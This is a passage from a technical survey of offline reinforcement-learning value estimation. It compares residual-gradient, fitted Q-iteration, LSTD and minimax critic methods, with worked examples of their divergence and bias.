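"Toward Efficient Gradient-Based Value Estimation" proposes replacing the gradient step with an approximate Gauss–Newton step, which uses least squares to find the change in coefficients that best cancels the current residuals. An exact Gauss–Newton step does not depend on the condition number, but it requires inverting a matrix with one row per coefficient. The approximation needs about as much computation per update as the residual gradient. On small control problems it was far faster than the residual gradient and competitive with temporal-difference learning. These tests do not show how well the method works on a fixed log, because the basic version needs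 two independently sampled next states for each state and action, and the learners collected their own data.

Other comparisons of speed are less one-sided once features are involved. In *TD(0) Converges Provably Faster than the Residual Gradient Algorithm*, Schoknecht and Merke (2003) prove that TD(0) is faster under certain conditions when values are stored in a table, but also show that neither algorithm is always faster with linear features. In earlier work on repeated updates over a fixed set of transitions, they found that a single step size ensures convergence for every dataset when the residual gradient algorithm interpolates values on a grid. In *A Worst-Case Comparison Between Temporal Difference and Residual Gradient*, Li (2008) finds that the residual gradient algorithm may give smaller temporal differences, while temporal-difference learning is more likely to predict values accurately.

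This slow convergence matters little when a batch learner evaluates a fixed policy using a moderate number of linear features, because it can find the minimum exactly by solving a system of linear equations. It matters for neural networks, which are usually trained by gradient descent.

### Baird's mixture of the two updates

Baird proposed residual algorithms to combine the speed of the temporal-difference update with the stability of the residual gradient. They multiply the extra term by a weight φ between 0 and 1:

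η δ ( ∇Q(s, a) − φγ∇Q(s', b') )

The update is the temporal-difference update when φ = 0 and the residual-gradient update when φ = 1. Each update multiplies the error in the self-looping state by 1 − η(1 − γ)(1 − φγ). At γ = 0.99 and η = 1, halving the error takes 137 updates with φ = 0.5, only about twice as many as with φ = 0.

Other problems require some of the extra term. Suppose one state has value θ and leads to a second state with value 2θ, every reward is zero, and the log contains only that transition. At γ = 0.99, δ is 0.98θ, so the temporal-difference update pushes θ away from its correct value of zero. The mixed update multiplies θ by 1 + 0.98η(1 − 1.98φ), which for small η moves θ toward zero only if φ is above about 0.505. Baird's rule uses the smallest φ at which the average update over the data points downhill on the squared residual. This keeps the convergence guarantee of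 the residual gradient while staying as close as possible to the faster temporal-difference update.

*Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* revisited Baird's residual algorithms for deep networks. Saleh and Jiang report that it got better results with them than with the standard update in DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions. When transitions are random, the mixture is still biased by having only one recorded next state per sample, because its extra term depends on the same next state as δ.

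## Fitted value iteration

Baird's mixture still moves the target slightly with every update. Fitted value iteration holds the target still while it fits the prediction, and only then computes a new target. With Q-functions and a log of n records, the version that searches for a policy is fitted Q-iteration:

1. Choose a starting function Q_0 from the function class, such as zero everywhere.
2. For each record i, compute the target y_i = r_i + γ max_b Q_{k−1}(s'_i, b) from the previous estimate.
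3. Let Q_k be the function in the class that minimises the average of (Q(s_i, a_i) − y_i)² over the log.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for K rounds, then act by the greedy policy of Q_K.

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the value of a given policy π in the same way, but with Q_{k−1}(s'_i, π(s'_i)) in place of the maximum. Step 3 is ordinary regression, so any regression method can do it, from least squares to neural networks.

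### Why a frozen target makes the noise harmless

The target y_i still depends on a single random next state, so the expected loss in step 3 is the squared distance between Q and T∗Q_{k−1} plus the variance of the target. But that variance now depends on Q_{k−1}, which is fixed during the regression, so it adds the same amount to the loss of every candidate Q. With unlimited data, the regression therefore returns the function in the class closest to T∗Q_{k−1}. With a finite log, noise in the targets makes each fit less accurate, but more records reduce this error.

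In the workshop example, with a table of values and unlimited data on all four state-action pairs, each round is an exact backup and reduces the largest error by at least 10%. After 51 rounds from the original guess, every value is therefore within 0.1 of Q∗, and the greedy policy repairs worn machines.

The split example, in which A leads to B or C at random, shows the correction more directly. Suppose fitted Q-iteration starts from the wrong answer that minimising the naive loss produced:

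| Value | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| D, stop | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D, go | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

In round 1, the values of B and C become their own recorded rewards, because the records from A no longer affect them. The value of "go" is still computed from the old value of C, so it becomes correct in round 2, and the greedy policy then stops. Further rounds change nothing. The method gives the same values if A is two states with identical features, one leading to B and the other to C. In that process, even minimising the true residual gave B and C values of 3/4 and 1/4.

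### A case where repeated regression diverges

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, constructed a process with two states and no decisions. The first state leads to the second, the second leads to itself, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The function class has one coefficient w and gives the states the values w and 2w, so w = 0 represents the true values exactly.

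Suppose the log contains equally many records from each state. Both targets are γ × 2w, since both transitions end in the second state. The next coefficient w' minimises

(w' − 2γw)² + (2w' − 2γw)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w' = 6γw, so w' = 6γw/5. If γ is above 5/6, each round moves w further from zero. At γ = 0.99, w grows by a factor of 1.188 per round, so if it starts at 1, it exceeds 5,000 after 50 rounds. More data would not help, because the transitions are deterministic and each regression is exact.

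The following table tracks one round at γ = 0.99, starting from w = 1.

| | First state | Second state | Largest value | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.58 |
| After the backup | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| After the regression | 1.19 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 1.88 |

The backup reduces the largest value but raises the root mean square, and the regression does the reverse. Together, the two steps increase both. In *Finite-Time Bounds for Sampling-Based Fitted Dynamic Programming*, Munos explains that, in general, dynamic programming contracts the largest error, whereas regression controls an average error.

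Minimising the Bellman residual on the same log finds the correct weight. The sum of squared residuals is w² × ((1 − 2γ)² + 4(1 − γ)²). The second factor is positive for every γ, so the minimum is at w = 0.

Each method therefore works on a problem where the other fails. Minimising the naive residual fails with random transitions and a full table, and fitted iteration fails with deterministic transitions and a restricted class. The second failure is easier to notice, because the values grow past the largest possible total reward, whereas the naive residual's values of 3/4 and 1/4 look plausible. But fitted iteration can also fail in a way that is hard to notice. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy cite an earlier example by Bertsekas in which the coefficients converge to a poor estimate although the class contains a good one.

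### Bellman completeness

The two-state example satisfies realisability because the class contains the true value function, but realisability concerns only that function. Fitted iteration solves a new regression problem in each round, with target T∗Q_{k−1}. If the class does not contain this target, the regression introduces an error that carries into the next round. In the example, the backup of (w, 2w) is (2γw, 2γw), which has the form (w', 2w') only when w is zero.

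Bellman completeness requires the class to contain T∗f for every f in the class. Then, with unlimited data covering every state-action pair, each round is an exact backup, and the largest error is multiplied by at most γ. Chen and Jiang point out that a finite class satisfying completeness also satisfies realisability, meaning that it contains Q∗. Repeated backups from any function in the class stay in the class and get ever closer to Q∗, and a finite class cannot contain infinitely many ever-closer functions, so the backups must reach Q∗.

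Adding functions to a class never harms realisability, but it can break completeness. In the two-state process, the class containing only the zero function is complete, because the backup of zero is zero. Adding all functions of the form (w, 2w) breaks completeness and allows the iteration to diverge. Adding every remaining pair of values produces a full table, which is complete again. In supervised learning, enlarging a class that underfits cannot make the best fit worse. As Jiang and Xie note, batch reinforcement learning offers no such assurance, which complicates the choice of class.

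Completeness does hold in some structured problems. When transition probabilities are inner products of features and rewards are linear in the features of (s, a), the backup of any function is also linear in those features. For a class that groups states and gives each group one value per action, Chen and Jiang prove that completeness is equivalent to bisimulation, which requires that, for every action, the states in a group have equal rewards and equal probabilities of moving to each group. This is much stricter than having equal optimal values. A state that gives a reward now and a state that leads to a larger reward later can have the same Q∗, and grouping them preserves realisability but breaks completeness.

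Approximate completeness can be enough. The usual measure of how far a class is from complete is the inherent Bellman error, the largest distance from any backup T∗f to the nearest function in the class. In the two-state example, it is infinite, because the distance is 0.63γ|w| and w can be any number. Munos argues that the inherent error falls as a class grows if rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state, because backups are then smooth functions and a rich enough class approximates all smooth functions. But a larger class also needs more data. Smoothness is thus a reason to use flexible regressors, though without it a larger class may give worse results.

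Completeness is sufficient but not necessary, since fitted iteration still converges to the right values when it uses a fixed grouping of states with equal Q∗. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realisability and good coverage are not enough in general. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, report that Foster and colleagues proved in 2021 that the two conditions do not suffice for learning from a reasonable amount of data. Any method therefore needs some further assumption in the worst case, though it need not be completeness.

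### How errors accumulate over the rounds

Suppose each regression has an error of at most ε at every state-action pair, so that Q_k is within ε of T∗Q_{k−1}. Since T∗ contracts the largest error by γ,

largest error of Q_k ≤ ε + γ × largest error of Q_{k−1}

After K rounds, the regression errors add up to at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ), and the starting error has shrunk by a factor of γ^K. The greedy action can be worse than the best action by up to twice the value error. The policy may repeat that mistake at every step, which adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss can reach 2ε/(1 − γ)² once the starting error is negligible.

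Munos states the standard version for functions of the state alone, where V^{π_k} is the value of the greedy policy after round k:

limsup ‖V∗ − V^{π_k}‖ ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² × limsup ‖ε_k‖

The norms take the largest absolute value, ε_k is the regression error in round k, and "limsup" means the largest value that keeps recurring as the rounds continue. The numerator has an extra γ because a greedy policy based on state values looks one step ahead, which discounts the error once.

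At γ = 0.99, the factor is 19,800. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 in each regression gives a bound of 198, which is uninformative because no policy's value can exceed 100. The corresponding bound for the Bellman residual has the factor 2/(1 − γ), so if the residual is at most 0.01 everywhere, the loss is at most 2.

These two numbers do not show that residual minimisation is a hundred times better, because they multiply different errors. The regression error compares Q_k with the backup of Q_{k−1}, whereas the residual compares Q_k with its own backup:

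largest residual of Q_k ≤ ε + γ × largest difference between Q_k and Q_{k−1}

If the estimates converge, the last term vanishes and the better factor applies to fitted iteration too. If they keep changing, successive estimates can differ by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which restores the second factor. Xie and Jiang stress that, contrary to a common belief, fitted Q-iteration does not control the Bellman residual, and that the quadratic dependence is tight for approximate value iteration.

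Part of the loss comes from acting on only the last estimate. Jiang and Xie treat K rounds of fitted Q-evaluation as solving a problem that ends after K steps, in which Q_k estimates the value with k steps left. An error made in round K − t then matters only t steps into the trajectory and is discounted by γ^t, so the errors in valuing a fixed policy sum to at most ε/(1 − γ). The bound for fitted Q-iteration has a second factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the method acts by Q_K at every step, although the same regressions could be used to act by Q_K first, then Q_{K−1}, and so on. Scherrer and Lesner showed in 2012 that cycling through the most recent greedy policies gives the better factor. At γ = 0.99 that takes about 100 policies, and Xie and Jiang believe this complexity is why the idea has not been widely adopted.

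With learned functions, the regression error is small on average over the data instead of everywhere, so a concentrability coefficient enters the bound. Munos needs the data to cover the states that any sequence of policies could reach, with each time step counted separately. For a finite class F that satisfies completeness, Chen and Jiang prove that the loss is at most a fraction α of the largest possible value, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of records is of the order of

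C ln(|F|/δ) / ( α² (1 − γ)⁴ )

and the number of rounds is large. Here C is the concentrability coefficient and |F| the number of functions. Halving the tolerated loss takes four times as many records. At γ = 0.99, the horizon contributes a factor of 100 million. The starting error also takes time to fade, and the part of the bound that it causes falls below 1 per cent of the largest value only after nearly 1,000 rounds.

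### The fixed point and the projected residual

ΠF denotes the function in the class closest to F on the data. With unlimited data, each round of fitted Q-evaluation sets Q_k = ΠT^πQ_{k−1}. If the rounds converge, their limit satisfies Q = ΠT^πQ and is called the projected fixed point. Fitted Q-evaluation is thus meant to make the projected residual Q − ΠT^πQ zero, whereas residual minimisation makes Q − T^πQ as small as possible.

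With d linear features φ_1, …, φ_d, one can find the fixed point without iterating, by solving d linear equations in the d coefficients of Q:

Σ_i φ_j(s_i, a_i) × ( r_i + γQ(s'_i, π(s'_i)) − Q(s_i, a_i) ) = 0, for j = 1, …, d

This is least-squares temporal-difference learning. In the two-state example, it solves the single equation (6γ − 5)w = 0, which gives the correct w = 0 for every γ except 5/6. Repeated regression diverges at γ = 0.9 even though its fixed point is correct.

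Least-squares policy iteration, introduced by Lagoudakis and Parr in 2003, uses this calculation to find a policy. It starts with any policy, solves the equations for that policy's Q-function, switches to the greedy policy for that Q-function, and repeats. Every round can use the same log, because the policy affects the equations only through the action π(s'_i) at each recorded next state. Munos gives a bound for the method with the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)³, which is about two million at γ = 0.99. The policies may also cycle instead of converging.

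The fixed point is less reliable when the class does not contain the true values. Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point or minimize the Bellman*, added rewards to the two-state example. If both states give a reward of 1 per step, they have the same true value, 1/(1 − γ). The class cannot represent this because it always gives the second state twice the value of the first. The table shows the first state's value under each method.

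| γ | True value of both states | Closest fit to the true values | Projected fixed point | Residual minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 15 | −0.38 |
| 0.83 | 5.88 | 3.53 | 150 | −0.58 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 | −7.5 | −0.88 |

The fixed point grows without limit as γ approaches 5/6, and its sign flips above 5/6. At γ = 0.8, repeated regression converges to values of 15 and 30, although the true values are both 5. The residual minimiser is closer to the true values than the fixed point at every γ and for every choice of rewards, but at γ = 0.9 it still assigns negative values to states that give a positive reward at every step.

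Scherrer explains the instability with Pythagoras's theorem. The residual has a part that the class can represent and a part at right angles to it, so

‖Q − T^πQ‖² = ‖Q − ΠT^πQ‖² + ‖ΠT^πQ − T^πQ‖²

Minimising the residual takes both terms into account, while the fixed point makes the first term zero regardless of the second. At γ = 0.8, the backup of 15 and 30 is 25 at both states, and the regression onto 25 and 25 returns 15 and 30. The projected residual is therefore zero, but the actual residuals are 10 and −5. A small residual implies a small projected residual, but not the reverse, so the residual minimiser has a general guarantee on its value error, given adequate coverage, and the fixed point has none. However, when the data come from the long-run distribution of the policy itself, the fixed point's error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error possible in the class, or about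 7 times at γ = 0.99.

The fixed point does better than residual minimisation when the class can represent the values of later states exactly but not those of earlier ones. Scherrer describes such problems in general terms, following an example by Sutton and colleagues, and the split example with two indistinguishable A states is one of them. The fixed point gives B and C their exact values, while residual minimisation makes those values less accurate to reduce the residual at A, which cannot be eliminated. This can greatly affect decisions, because an action's estimated value depends on the estimated values of the states it leads to.

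To see which effect is more common, Scherrer generated random chains of 2 to 30 states, in which each state either repeats or leads to the next one. The rewards, features and weights on the states were also random. He tried every number of features up to the number of states and four discount factors from 0.9 to 0.999, with 400 problems for each combination. The fixed point was closer to the true values than the residual minimiser in more than half of the problems. But the ratio of the fixed point's error to the residual minimiser's was above 1 on average, because the fixed point's error was sometimes much larger.

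That average slightly overstates the case for the residual. If each method had twice the other's error in half of the problems, the ratio of their errors would average 1.25 whichever one was the numerator. Scherrer's comparison of each method with the best possible fit is more convincing. The fixed point's average error spiked sharply while the residual minimiser's varied smoothly, and he calls the fixed point the riskier of the two. However, he computed both solutions from known transition probabilities, so his comparison leaves out the main difficulty with the residual, which is estimating it from a log. One can estimate the fixed point directly from a log because the recorded differences enter its equations without being squared. Scherrer also derived the tightest error bounds that hold for all rewards, but found them of little use for predicting which method would do better on a given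 problem.

### Ways to prevent divergence

The oldest remedy restricts the regression method. Gordon showed in 1995 that fitted iteration is stable with methods he called averagers, which predict a weighted average of the targets at each point, using non-negative weights that add up to at most 1 and do not depend on the targets. Examples are nearest-neighbour prediction and the regression trees that Ernst and colleagues used for fitted Q-iteration, provided the splits stay the same from round to round. If two sets of targets differ by at most some amount, the fitted values differ by no more than that, so the regression cannot undo the contraction. In the two-state example, the fitted value of the second state is 0.4 times the first target plus 0.8 times the second. These weights add up to 1.2, and the iteration diverges when 1.2γ exceeds 1.

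Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove a guarantee for the simplest averager, which splits the states into groups and gives each group one value. If optimal values differ by at most e within any group, the estimates converge to within e/(1 − γ) of the optimal values, and the greedy policy loses at most 2γe/(1 − γ)². With e = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, these limits are 10 and 1,980. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call the wide margin distressing because some problem attains it, but they expect real applications to come near it only rarely. Averagers also cannot predict values beyond the range of their targets, as linear models and neural networks can.

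Fitted value iteration with a linear model can converge without a change of features if the regression is constrained so that it never magnifies the largest difference between two sets of targets. Lizotte (2011), cited by Chen and Jiang, took this approach. In the two-state example, the constraint changes the update from w' = 1.2γw to w' = γw, which converges for every γ but fits each round's targets less well. Capping the values is not enough. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, but with a cap of 100 the iteration stops at values of 50 and 100 instead of zero.

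In deep reinforcement learning, the learner computes its targets with a target network, a second copy of its network that it updates only occasionally or slowly. DQN, the Atari-playing algorithm, does this, and Chen and Jiang describe it as an approximation to fitted Q-iteration when the copy changes slowly and the data come from other policies. Learning with a target network can therefore diverge just as it can with a frozen target. In the two-state example at γ = 0.99, if training between updates of the copy covers only a tenth of the distance to the regression's solution, w still grows by 1.9 per cent per update, instead of 18.8 per cent. Some of Fujimoto and colleagues' robot runs also diverged despite slowly updated targets.

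van der Laan and Kallus keep the regression and the frozen target and change only the weight of each record. Fitted Q-evaluation is unstable because the regression measures error under the data distribution, in which the backup need not contract. They weight the records to match a distribution d under which it does. To define d, draw a state from the data, follow the policy π from there, and count the visits to each pair, discounting by a factor β per step. If d' is the distribution one step after d, then

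d = (1 − β) × starting distribution + β × d'

so no pair's share under d' is more than 1/β times its share under d. A backup multiplies the difference between two functions by γ and averages it over the next step. Measured by its root mean square under d, the difference therefore shrinks by a factor of γ/√β or smaller, which is below 1 if β is greater than γ². A regression with the same weights cannot increase it again, as long as the function class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members.

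In the two-state example with β = γ = 0.99, d gives the first state a share of 0.005 and the second 0.995. Each record from the first state therefore gets a weight of 0.01, and each from the second a weight of 1.99. The update becomes w' = 0.991w, which converges slowly to the correct answer, though slightly faster than the guaranteed factor of 0.995. The unweighted method would also have converged if fewer than about 4 per cent of the records had come from the first state.

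The limit is at most 1/(1 − γ/√β) times as far from Q^π as the closest function in the class, a factor of about 200 at these settings. If the class contains Q^π, the limit therefore equals Q^π, even if the class is not complete. A larger β makes the iteration contract faster but makes the weights more uneven, so the estimate may be noisier.

The method's drawback is that the learner has to estimate the weights, which are ratios of how often each state-action pair occurs under the policy to how often it occurs in the data. These ratios exist only if the data cover everything the policy does, so the method would not apply to the robot logs with noisy actions, where the expert's exact actions never appear. Errors in the weights do little harm when the class is nearly complete, because the weights matter only to the extent that the class cannot represent the backups. The theory excludes standard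 neural networks, whose function classes are not convex. The method also evaluates a fixed policy, so a learner searching for a better one would have to re-estimate the weights each time the policy changed.

With exact weights, the method stayed stable on a version of Baird's seven-state example and on random processes where unweighted regression converged slowly or diverged. van der Laan and Kallus then estimated the weights from data in a randomised cart-and-pole problem, using 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions and γ = 0.98. Weighting reduced the average error in the policy's value by 14 per cent, from 6.000 to 5.148, and gave the better estimate on 44 of the 50 datasets. The effective sample size after weighting was about 76 per cent of the actual size, so the policy's visits resembled the data fairly closely. The gain has not yet been measured under a severe mismatch, where unweighted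 regression is most likely to diverge and the weights are hardest to estimate.

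## Residual objectives that correct the bias

Fitted iteration removes the noise penalty, but it does not minimise a single objective, and its regressions may never converge. Other methods still minimise the Bellman residual but estimate it differently. Each needs something besides the logged data, such as a simulator, a model of the next state or a second function class.

### Two independent next states

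For one sampled next state, let

δ = r + γ max_b Q(s', b) − Q(s, a)

Averaged over next states, δ equals the residual T∗Q − Q at (s, a). The naive loss squares δ, which adds the variance. Baird's remedy, double sampling, draws two next states independently from the same pair and multiplies the two differences. The average product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

average of δ₁δ₂ = (T∗Q − Q)²

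In the workshop, the guess for running a good machine gives δ = 3 if the machine stays good and δ = −4.2 if it wears. In two independent draws, the machine stays good in both with probability 0.64, stays good in only one with probability 0.32 and wears in both with probability 0.04. The average product of the two δ values is 0.64 × 9 − 0.32 × 12.6 + 0.04 × 17.64 = 2.43, which is the true residual of 1.56 squared. The naive loss at the same state-action pair was 10.73.

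Duan and colleagues use the second next state only to estimate the variance. They subtract half the squared difference between the two next-state values from the naive loss. This works because the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. For common parametric classes, their bound on the excess mean squared residual shrinks as 1/√n.

A learner with a simulator can also average over m next states to form one target, but the loss still includes a term equal to variance/m. With 100 draws, this term falls from 8.29 to 0.08 in the workshop example. Splitting the draws into two groups of 50 and multiplying the two average differences removes it.

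A fixed log contains a second next state only where the same state and action occur twice, which is rare in a large state space. A learner that keeps only the repeated pairs discards most of its data and gives extra weight to common states. Antos and colleagues set double sampling aside as neither realistic nor sample-efficient unless samples are easy to generate.

### When one next state is enough

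If transitions are deterministic, a second draw would be identical to the first, so every log already contains it. Saleh and Jiang build their method on this observation and extend it to mild randomness. Suppose that the function class contains Q∗ and that the learner finds the exact minimiser of the expected naive loss. Its loss cannot exceed that of Q∗, which consists only of variance, and its mean squared residual cannot exceed its loss. Therefore

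mean squared residual of the minimiser ≤ average variance of the targets at Q∗

With equal weights on the four workshop pairs, the left side is 0.66 and the right side is 1.49. The minimiser still never repairs the machine, so this variance is too large for the workshop.

Saleh and Jiang tested the limit on Mountain-Car by replacing the learner's chosen action with a random one some of the time. As they raised the share of random actions, Q-learning's performance fell slightly, while residual minimisation's fell gradually but by a lot. Each method gathered its own data, so the comparison also reflects differences in exploration.

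They also argue that determinism is hard to define once a learner sees only features. One can describe any random process as a deterministic one whose random numbers are all drawn at the start and hidden in the state. A learner that cannot see those numbers has the same difficulty as one facing real randomness. In the split example, the hidden information is whether the state is A1 or A2.

### Estimating the next-state distribution

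Another option is to borrow next states from similar records. Write y_j for the target computed from record j. Local averaging replaces y_i with a weighted average

Σ_j w_ij y_j

where w_ij is large when records i and j have similar states and actions. The weights do not depend on Q, so the learner computes them once and reuses them for every candidate function. Averaging k equally weighted neighbours leaves about 1/k of the variance in the loss. Raising k reduces that remainder, but it brings in records whose true backups differ. Antos and colleagues rejected this approach too, because it requires a definition of "proximity", which is hard to give when a state mixes, say, a temperature with a fault code.

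Kernel embedding methods compute the weights by regression. If a next-state value is linear in features of s', its expected value is the same linear function of the expected features. One regression of next-state features on (s, a) therefore works for every Q in the class. With n records, the exact solution involves an n × n matrix, which takes a lot of memory and computation when the dataset is large. The argument also suits evaluating a fixed policy better than searching for one, because the maximum of several linear functions is generally not linear in the same features.

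Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the distribution from a fitted model. Their "residuals" are the model's prediction errors, not Bellman residuals. They assume that

s' = f(s, a) + noise

where the noise has the same distribution at every state and action. The learner fits f by regression and records the N prediction errors. To predict what follows any pair, it adds each error to the model's prediction, which gives N equally likely next states. The resulting approximate Bellman operator is a contraction, and Zhu and Yu prove that its fixed point approaches Q∗ as the log grows.

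They then run deep Q-learning inside the fitted model instead of minimising a Bellman residual, although a learner could use the same N next states to approximate T∗Q at every recorded pair. They tested this on the cart-and-pole problem with random noise added to the cart's position, using logs of 500 to 1,000 trajectories and five runs. Longer logs gave better policies. Policies trained in a model without the added errors earned higher rewards in training but poor ones in the true environment.

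The method has demanding assumptions, and the workshop example violates the one about noise because only running a good machine has a random outcome. If a good machine is coded as 1 and a worn one as 0, running a good machine leads to 0.8 on average, with errors of +0.2 and −0.8. Pooling these errors across all transitions makes repair look risky, because the model then predicts that a repaired machine sometimes ends up at 0.2 instead of 1.

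Zhu and Yu say that the data need not cover every state and action, but their theorem assumes that the regression becomes accurate at every state and action, so the coverage requirement becomes a requirement on the model. The theorem also requires that nearby states separate by no more than about 1 per cent per step at γ = 0.99. In the standard cart-and-pole simulation, a small tilt of an almost upright pole grows by about 8 per cent per step, so the guarantee would not cover that system.

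### Subtracting the best critic's loss

Antos and colleagues remove the variance without modelling the next state. They fit a second function g, the critic, to the same targets as Q and subtract its loss:

loss(Q, g) = average of [ (Q(s_i, a_i) − y_i)² − (g(s_i, a_i) − y_i)² ]

Both squares use the target y_i computed from Q. The expected value of the first is ‖Q − T∗Q‖² plus the variance of the target, and that of the second is ‖g − T∗Q‖² plus the same variance. The variances cancel, which leaves

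‖Q − T∗Q‖² − ‖g − T∗Q‖²

The difference (Q − y)² − (g − y)² equals (Q − g)(Q + g − 2y). This is linear in the noisy target y, so for fixed Q and g its expected value depends only on the mean of y, and one sampled next state per transition is enough for an unbiased estimate.

For each Q, the learner finds the critic g that maximises the loss, which amounts to ordinary regression onto the targets. It then chooses the Q with the smallest maximum loss. If the critic class contains T∗Q, the best critic is T∗Q, and the maximum loss equals the true mean squared residual.

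In the split example, suppose both functions are tables. At A, the best critic predicts the average of the values of B and C, and at B and C it fits the targets exactly.

| Per episode | True values (1/2, 1, 0) | Naive minimiser (1/2, 3/4, 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive loss | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Best critic's loss | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Difference | 0 | 1/16 |

The order reverses, and the true values now have the lowest possible loss. At D, the value of "go" becomes 0 and the greedy policy correctly stops.

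Antos and colleagues defined the loss for a fixed policy, with T^π in place of T∗. They also divided each record's term by the probability that the old policy chose the recorded action. They wanted all actions to count equally because the old policy may well have favoured poor ones. This weighting requires knowing the old policy, which must have taken every action with positive probability.

### The guarantee, and what it asks of the critic class

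Chen and Jiang analyse the version with T∗. They assume that the value class contains Q∗ and that the critic class contains T∗Q for every Q in the value class. This is a completeness assumption in which the backups must lie in a separate class, which makes the value class easier to enlarge. As Duan and colleagues explain for problems with a fixed number of steps, adding one function to a complete class means adding its backup to the class for the previous step, then the backup of that backup, and so on to the first step. With a separate critic class, only the new function's own backup has to be added, and it goes in the critic class.

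Xie and Jiang later sharpened the guarantee. The greedy policy loses at most a fraction α of the largest possible value, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of records is of the order of

C ln(|F||G|/δ) / ( α² (1 − γ)² )

where |F| and |G| are the sizes of the value and critic classes and C measures coverage of every policy the value class can produce. Chen and Jiang's earlier bound for the same method, like the one for fitted Q-iteration, contained (1 − γ)⁴. At γ = 0.99, the horizon now contributes a factor of 10,000 instead of 100 million.

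When the critic class can only approximate the backups, the bound on the lost reward grows by 2√2 × √C/(1 − γ) times the approximation error. With C = 25, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 adds about 14 to the bound, while the largest possible loss is 100.

A learner can build such a class if it has a list of candidate models of the process and knows that one is correct. Chen and Jiang's value class contains the optimal Q-function of each model, and their critic class contains the backup of each of those functions under each model. Both assumptions then hold. With 1,000 models, there are up to a million critics, but the logarithm in the bound only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8. The learner must solve every model, so the construction shows what is possible with unlimited computation.

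### A critic class that is too small

If the critic cannot represent T∗Q, the loss equals the true mean squared residual minus the squared distance from T∗Q to the nearest function the critic can represent. The loss therefore underestimates the residual by an amount that cannot be determined from the loss alone.

Scherrer's two-state process shows how large the Bellman residuals can be when the corrected loss is zero. At γ = 0.8, both states have a true value of 5, but the function class can only assign them values of the form w and 2w. If the critic comes from the same class, the corrected loss is zero at the projected fixed point, where the states' estimated values are 15 and 30 and their Bellman residuals are 10 and −5.

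If the same linear class represents both the value function and the auxiliary function that corrects the bias, minimising the corrected loss gives the same solution as least-squares temporal-difference learning. It therefore has the same instability when the class cannot represent the true values.

A larger critic class does not help here. With a full table as the critic, the loss becomes the true residual, whose minimiser gives the first state a value of −0.38. This differs from the answer with the smaller critic but is still bad, because no value function of the form (w, 2w) can equal (5, 5).

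In the variant of the split example where A stands for two states with identical features, the critic's limits do no harm. Like Q, the critic cannot tell the two states apart, so it predicts their average. The part of the residual it misses is the part that no learner with these features could reduce, and the minimiser gives B and C their true values.

### A critic class that is too large

If the critic is flexible enough to fit every target exactly, its loss is zero, so the learner subtracts nothing and minimises the naive loss.

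Suppose we replace A in the split example with a huge number of distinct states, each leading to B or C at random. The value class gives them all one shared value, but the critic has a separate entry for each. With m records per state, the critic fits each state's sample average, so its loss is too low by 1/m of the variance. That part of the variance stays in the objective and pulls the values of B and C together.

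| Records of each A state | Share of the variance left | Value of C | Choice at D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 0.25 | go (wrong) |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.17 | stop |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.10 | stop |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.05 | stop |

The true value of C is 0. For a linear critic with d features fitted to n records, ordinary regression theory gives the share of the bias left as d/n when the noise has the same variance everywhere. With 1,000 features and 100,000 records, 1 per cent is left. A neural network with more coefficients than records may leave all of it, especially after long training. A learner can detect this by comparing the critic's loss on its training records with its loss on held-out records, because a critic that has memorised the noise has a low loss only on the training records.

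The critic class must therefore contain the Bellman backup of every candidate value function, yet be small relative to the logged dataset. The size of the class enters the guarantees through the term ln|G|.

### How the solution compares with fitted Q-iteration

When Q and the critic come from the same class, the largest value of the loss over all critics, for a given Q, is the loss of Q on its own targets minus the smallest loss any function in the class achieves on those targets. It is never negative, because the critic could equal Q. It is zero exactly when Q is the best fit in the class to its own targets, so another round of fitted Q-iteration would return Q unchanged.

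Chen and Jiang conclude that, for a given log, if the minimax loss reaches zero, its solution is a fixed point of fitted Q-iteration. If fitted Q-iteration converges, the function it converges to solves the minimax problem. If the minimax loss stays above zero, fitted Q-iteration has no fixed point and oscillates.

The oscillation can occur with a class of only two functions. Let two states lead to each other with zero reward and γ = 0.9, and let the class contain only the value functions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The backup of (1, 0) is (0, 0.9), and the closest function in the class is (0, 1). The backup of (0, 1) is (0.9, 0), and the closest function is (1, 0), so fitted iteration alternates between the two for ever. The minimax loss is 0.9 for both functions, so the choice of minimiser is arbitrary, but the positive loss at least shows that the class does not fit the problem.

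Fitted iteration can also fail to converge when a fixed point exists. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's process, where the values are again w and 2w but all rewards are zero, each round multiplies w by 1.188 at γ = 0.99. The minimax loss is proportional to (0.188w)², so its minimum is at the correct value, w = 0.

The minimax method is therefore more stable and has a better dependence on the horizon, but it requires solving a nested problem. The inner regression changes whenever Q changes, and the outer problem is still non-convex because of the maximum over actions.

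### The dual form and the kernel loss

Another derivation of the corrected loss starts from a fact about squares. For any number u,

u² = max over h of (2hu − h²)

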